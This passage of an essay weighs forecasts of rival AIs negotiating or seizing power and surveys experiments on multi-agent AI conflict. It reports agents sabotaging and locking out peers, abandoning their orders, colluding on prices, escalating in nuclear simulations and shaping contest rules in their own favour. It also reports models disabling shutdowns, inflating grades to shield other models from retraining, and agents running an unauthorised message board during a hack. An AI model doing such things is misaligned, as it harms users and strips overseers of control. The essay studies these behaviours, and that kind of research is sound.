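Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, comments that the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty in Veld's story is a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. But people decide what the AIs do in those exercises, so the results mostly reflect what people expect of AIs.

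Veld acknowledges that the deal could fail at any time, and that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then try to take over and a world war would follow. He finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely, and wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He was surprised that his ending came so close to the happier one in *AI 2027*, from which he had taken the idea. The two stories therefore aren't independent predictions that AIs would make a deal.

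A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's site also pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that they have powerful weapons while keeping those weapons secret. The earlier example of the secret software flaw has the same difficulty, and the story does not explain how the AIs solve it. The same reader wondered why other countries would sign the treaty without asking why America was giving up its advantage.

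Another critic thought the story neglects the possibility of a war over chips, in which governments might destroy chip-making regions if that served their long-term interests. The objection is strong, because the peace depends on factories producing new chips for nearly a year, which makes them an obvious bombing target for anyone who wants the treaty to fail.

A third reader doubted that humans would remain in charge, because Consensus-1 would manage so much that officials could approve its decisions but not check them. Veld partly agrees, writing that many world leaders trust Consensus-1 and are eventually betrayed. If humans did lose all influence, the second story would also end in a human-absent world, with three AIs at peace under an enforcer they had designed.

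Kokotajlo and colleagues are just as frank about the limits of *AI 2027*. Well before the deal, they write that they are guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Kokotajlo has a good record of forecasting what AI systems can do, but that is little evidence of how two superintelligences would bargain. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander describes how well a forecast Kokotajlo made in 2021 had held up, although that forecast put AI's first victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, about three years too late.

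### How reality compares with the pace of *AI 2027*

In early 2026, AI progress seemed slower than the scenario had predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measures it could quantify was about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes to their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

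They changed their forecasts much more on 10 November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), if that is right, AI is speeding up AI research as much as *AI 2027* predicted for five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

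The evidence for this is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data from their report. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

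In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the forecasters are looking at the wrong data. He compares *AI 2027* with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AIs can handle only much shorter pieces of it. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

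None of this tests whether rival AIs would make a deal. But if AI research speeds up as sharply as Lifland and colleagues expect, a three-month lead will be a bigger advantage than it is today, and the leading AI in either scenario would have less reason to negotiate.

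## What experiments with present AI agents show

AI agents already sabotage one another when people give them incompatible orders. Anthropic noticed something like this in real use of its Claude models and recreated it in an experiment, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The experiment is the closest thing so far to a test of whether machines would fight over orders from humans.

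### Three copies with three different orders

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a program's backend (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. Anthropic assigned each copy a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and told it to rewrite the backend in that language. At first, no copy knew the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

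Every model tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies shut down each other's programs, protected their own, and disguised some of their software as another copy's work. In many runs one copy locked the others out of the server. These count as fights in this report because at least one system disabled another.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one copy won by locking the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the copies agreed on how to end the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, about 118 of 120. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were settled by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

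The truces make the newest models look more peaceful than they were. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one copy won by force before letting its rivals back in and making peace. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly. An AI can easily let a rival back onto a server, but it could not quickly undo the destruction of that rival's data centres.

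It is also unclear why the winners relented. One copy of Mythos Preview, considering a lockout, called it "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". If the copies held back out of concern for people, they would have less reason to do so once people were gone.

### Where the quarrel came from

The three copies had the same training and no history with one another. They would have had nothing to fight over if all three had received the same instructions, so the conflict came entirely from what humans told them to do.

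This fight did not come from a human rivalry, however. Three colleagues on good terms could have given the same orders without noticing the contradiction. Humans still seem to have started the fight, because nothing but their orders caused it. The test proposed earlier gives the opposite result, because the systems would still have fought if their principals had been on good terms. That test leaves out quarrels that people start by accident, and there might be many of these. A single company could leave behind thousands of agents whose orders conflict in ways that nobody had time to discover.

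The fighting often stopped when the copies realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they left written apologies, removed their sabotage and explained the contradiction. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. Part of the conflict therefore arose because the copies misread each other's motives, which they could correct by communicating.

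Correcting the mistake did not make the orders compatible. Two military AIs ordered to hold the same strait could understand each other perfectly and still both have to hold it. In many of the truces, the Claude copies dealt with their conflicting orders by asking a human to intervene, but nobody would answer that request after humans are gone.

The copies might then wait indefinitely, start fighting again after a day or a year, or find a way to settle the dispute themselves. A four-hour run is too short to show which they would do. Copies that knew from the start that no human could settle the dispute might also have been slower to stop fighting, because a truce would have left them with no prospect of a decision.

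### A contest instead of a fight

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled their dispute over the backend themselves. They agreed to a tournament that compared how well the backend performed in each language. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust version won, and the Go and TypeScript copies gave up their claims to the backend and abandoned their users' orders.

The backend was something like the indivisible prizes discussed earlier, because only one copy could fully carry out its order. Powell objected to settling such disputes by lottery because the loser might fight anyway. The losing copies didn't fight, although they were held to the result only by an agreement they had negotiated themselves. But they had lost only a choice of programming language. An AI that faced permanent shutdown if it lost would have a much stronger reason to reject the result.

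The Rust copy also tried to get a test that it would win. It wrote in its notes that Rust would probably come out ahead, and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and warned itself not to be seen looking for a favourable one. A test of how easily people could read the code might have favoured another language.

If the copies agree to hold a contest, they will therefore dispute its rules instead of the prize. Suppose a speed test gives the Rust copy an 80% chance of winning and the other two 10% each, while a random draw would give each copy a one-in-three chance. The other two should prefer the draw, and should accept the speed test only if continuing to fight would be worth less to them than a 10% chance of winning. If they don't know how fast each version will be, they may accept the test without realising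 how bad their odds are.

From the users' point of view, the peaceful ending was also a failure, since two of the agents abandoned their orders without permission. But after humans are gone, the same willingness to compromise could end a conflict that people had left behind. This suggests that an AI may not keep fighting forever just because nobody is left to cancel its orders.

### Copies that think alike

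Anthropic also tested whether Claude copies would compete on price. Three to eight copies sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Buyers in this type of game go to the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to keep undercutting each other until they earn almost nothing. Copies with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, the copies still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

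Collusion can last without anyone to enforce it. Suppose, for example, that three sellers charge 15 for goods that cost them 10, and 90 buyers divide evenly among them. Each seller earns 150 per round. If one cuts its price to 14, it gets all 90 buyers and earns 360. But if the others match the cut in the next round, each seller earns only 120 from then on. The seller that cut its price first gains 210, then loses 30 in every later round, so the gain is gone after seven of those rounds.

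Rival AIs might keep the peace for the same reason, if each would quickly notice a violation and survive to respond. Violations are obvious when prices are public but not when weapons are hidden, and a successful first strike leaves nobody to retaliate.

Copies of Claude did not always cooperate with each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Their close similarity alone was not enough to make them cooperate. The short programs in program equilibrium are also similar to each other, but they cooperate because each one checks the other's code before it chooses.

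AI agents can make shortages worse. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. No agent had attacked another, so this was not a fight.

Another test gives reason to doubt that copies with the same goal can resolve their differences just by sharing what they know. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, the deciding facts were scattered among them, and no agent had any reason to hide what it knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, but groups of the other models did so in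 only 17% to 36%.

Some agents avoided conflict by working separately. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game together. The older models often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had fewer such clashes, mainly because their agents rarely changed each other's files. Two AIs could divide a continent in the same way, but they could not divide a single backend or the only factory that makes chips.

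### Simulated nuclear crises

Models from rival companies were much less accommodating when they commanded nuclear weapons in a simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and the announcement could be false.

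| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose it, and its two all-out wars came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

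Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns of play. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Threats did little to calm the other side, which reduced its aggression after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level.

The lack of concessions is weaker evidence against the view that capable AIs would bargain than it looks, because every game ended with a winner, either by a knockout or by a comparison of the two sides' positions at the end. A player that cares only about winning gains nothing from a compromise, like the two AIs in the earlier example that each wanted only to hold more provinces than the other. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may have treated any concession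 as fatal to their reputation. Scoring the models by how much of their own country survived would help show whether the lack of concessions came from the models or from the game.

The scenarios about rising and declining powers have a similar problem. In all of those games, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. But in one explanation, Claude cited an explicit statement in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. The model may have been following a hint instead of working out the danger for itself.

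GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate was zero in the open-ended games and 75% in those with deadlines, where it surprised opponents that had learned to expect restraint from it. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, an AI that had kept the peace for years might behave very differently if it expected to lose its advantage permanently within a week.

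Claude's opponents were also slow to see through its announcements. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70% of the time. The other models had a record of its earlier moves but did not adapt. Newer models may be harder to fool. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The lying scout followed a script, though, whereas an intelligent rival would try to keep its lies consistent.

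Every model used nuclear weapons when it played against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude first used them on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Payne takes this as a sign that high credibility on both sides can speed up escalation. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns. One game for each pair is too few to support a general rule.

### Repeated games between companies' models

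AI models from rival companies can also cooperate almost all the time. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten simple strategies such as tit for tat. Each tournament had five phases, and types that scored well in one phase got more places in the next, much as successful types spread in the hawk-dove game.

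The experimenters varied the chance that a match would end after each round. This matters because a defector can be punished only if there is another round. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If the chance of ending is 10%, a player that always cooperates can expect about 29 points, and one that always defects about 14. If the chance is 75%, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector about 5.3. With these payoffs, always defecting against such an opponent scores higher when the chance of another round is below about 50%.

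Google's model cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, and OpenAI's did not. When the chance of ending was 10%, Google's model cooperated 85% of the time and OpenAI's 88%. When the chance was 75%, Google's model cooperated only 2% of the time and OpenAI's 96%. Google's model grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, and OpenAI's ended with none. The other eight places went to a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting.

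In the last tournament, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played each other, along with one player that chose at random and another that tried to work out its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time, so coming from different companies did not prevent cooperation when play was likely to continue. The models were small and are now out of date, and each tournament took place only once, so the exact figures mean little.

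AIs that outlasted humans might expect to deal with each other for a very long time, which should favour cooperation. But they could also destroy a rival, an option that players in the prisoner's dilemma didn't have. In Payne's nuclear games, where a player could win by knockout, most games ended that way. A company's models may also behave differently from one setting to another. When time was short, OpenAI's small model kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons in Payne's nuclear games.

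### Models that protect other models

Other experiments have found something that looks like solidarity. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models routine jobs, such as grading another model's work or managing its files. If the model did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that all seven sometimes prevented this, though nobody had asked them to. They raised the other model's grades, interfered with the shutdown or moved a copy of the model to safety.

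In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task and called it unethical. Models were less protective of those that had been uncooperative toward them, but all seven still protected them to some degree. Some models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and 1% when it was alone.

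Google DeepMind had found that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came mostly from prompts that stressed how important the models' goals were. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, says that her team's prompts did not do this. Her team does not know why the models acted as they did. The models may have been playing a role, imitating stories from their training data, or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm to people.

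Whatever the reason, a model lost little by protecting the other. The two were not competing for anything, and the threat came from humans. The Claude copies with conflicting orders faced no shared threat, and they shut down each other's programs. A model that protects another from human operators might still disable it to get the last power station.

Apparent loyalty to other models may also be loyalty to certain behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models often misgraded another Claude model's ethical refusals when an honest grade would have led developers to train the model to stop refusing. Other companies' models did so far less often. An AI with this kind of loyalty might defend any system that shared its values and oppose a copy of itself that no longer did.

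Agents from one company have also cooperated on a large scale outside these experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments shared an unauthorised message board and worked together for days in July 2026. The incident included a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Goedecke, in *Help peer*, quotes one agent's reasoning that helping another would not directly benefit its own task but might be useful later, and concludes that present models do not cooperate by default.

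Goedecke argues that AIs can escape destructive competition only if a single AI becomes supremely powerful, or if copies of the same model come to see themselves as one and cannot imagine having separate goals. Goedecke expects neither, because companies run many copies at once and train them to do well in individual conversations. A shared identity would also be easy to exploit, since an outsider could pose as another copy. But Goedecke's argument leaves out the binding agreements and jointly designed successors that others expect AIs to use. None of these experiments let agents inspect each other's code or build such a successor, so they are not evidence that those methods would fail.

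### An experiment closer to the question

The agents in these studies mostly followed instructions, whereas an AI that outlasted humans might have goals nobody gave it. The experiments that came closest to a real fight used copies of one model, and those that used models from different companies were games in which the loser gave up nothing it needed. The agents also knew that humans existed and might read their notes or step in.

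A better experiment could put models from different companies in charge of parts of a small, isolated data centre for several weeks. Each would need computing capacity for its own work, with perhaps one proving theorems and another designing proteins. An agent that lost capacity would run more slowly, and one that lost all of it would stop. Researchers could train small models to have these goals instead of writing them into a prompt, so that the agents would not simply be following an order. They would score each agent on the work it completed, not on whether it beat its rival.

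To test how much human rivalries matter, researchers could tell some agents that their owners were enemies and others that their owners were allies, and keep everything else the same. If 40% of the runs with hostile owners ended in a fight and 15% of those with friendly owners did, the difference of 25 percentage points would roughly measure the effect of the rivalry. Researchers could also give another group of agents contradictory orders from friendly owners, to see how often people start fights by accident.

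The owners would stop answering partway through some of the runs, and the agents would find convincing signs that nobody was coming back. In other runs, a human would remain available. With 120 runs of each kind, a fall in truces from 98% to 80% would be easy to distinguish from chance, but a fall from 98% to 95% would not. The runs would have to continue long after the owners stopped answering, because an agent might wait for an answer at first and then give up.

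The agents would also need realistic ways to make peace or fight. They could divide the capacity, hold a lottery, inspect each other's code, build a simple program to enforce a deal, or disable a rival. The researchers could make the advantage of attacking first smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting in some runs, and larger in others. If the agents fought equally often in both cases, the bargaining model would predict their behaviour poorly.

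Agents might still suspect they are being tested and behave better because of it. Present models have also learned in training to be considerate toward people, and some of that may carry over to other AIs. A system that had escaped its developers' control might have lost this habit or never acquired it. Experiments that included models with less of this training would show how much the peaceful behavior depended on it.
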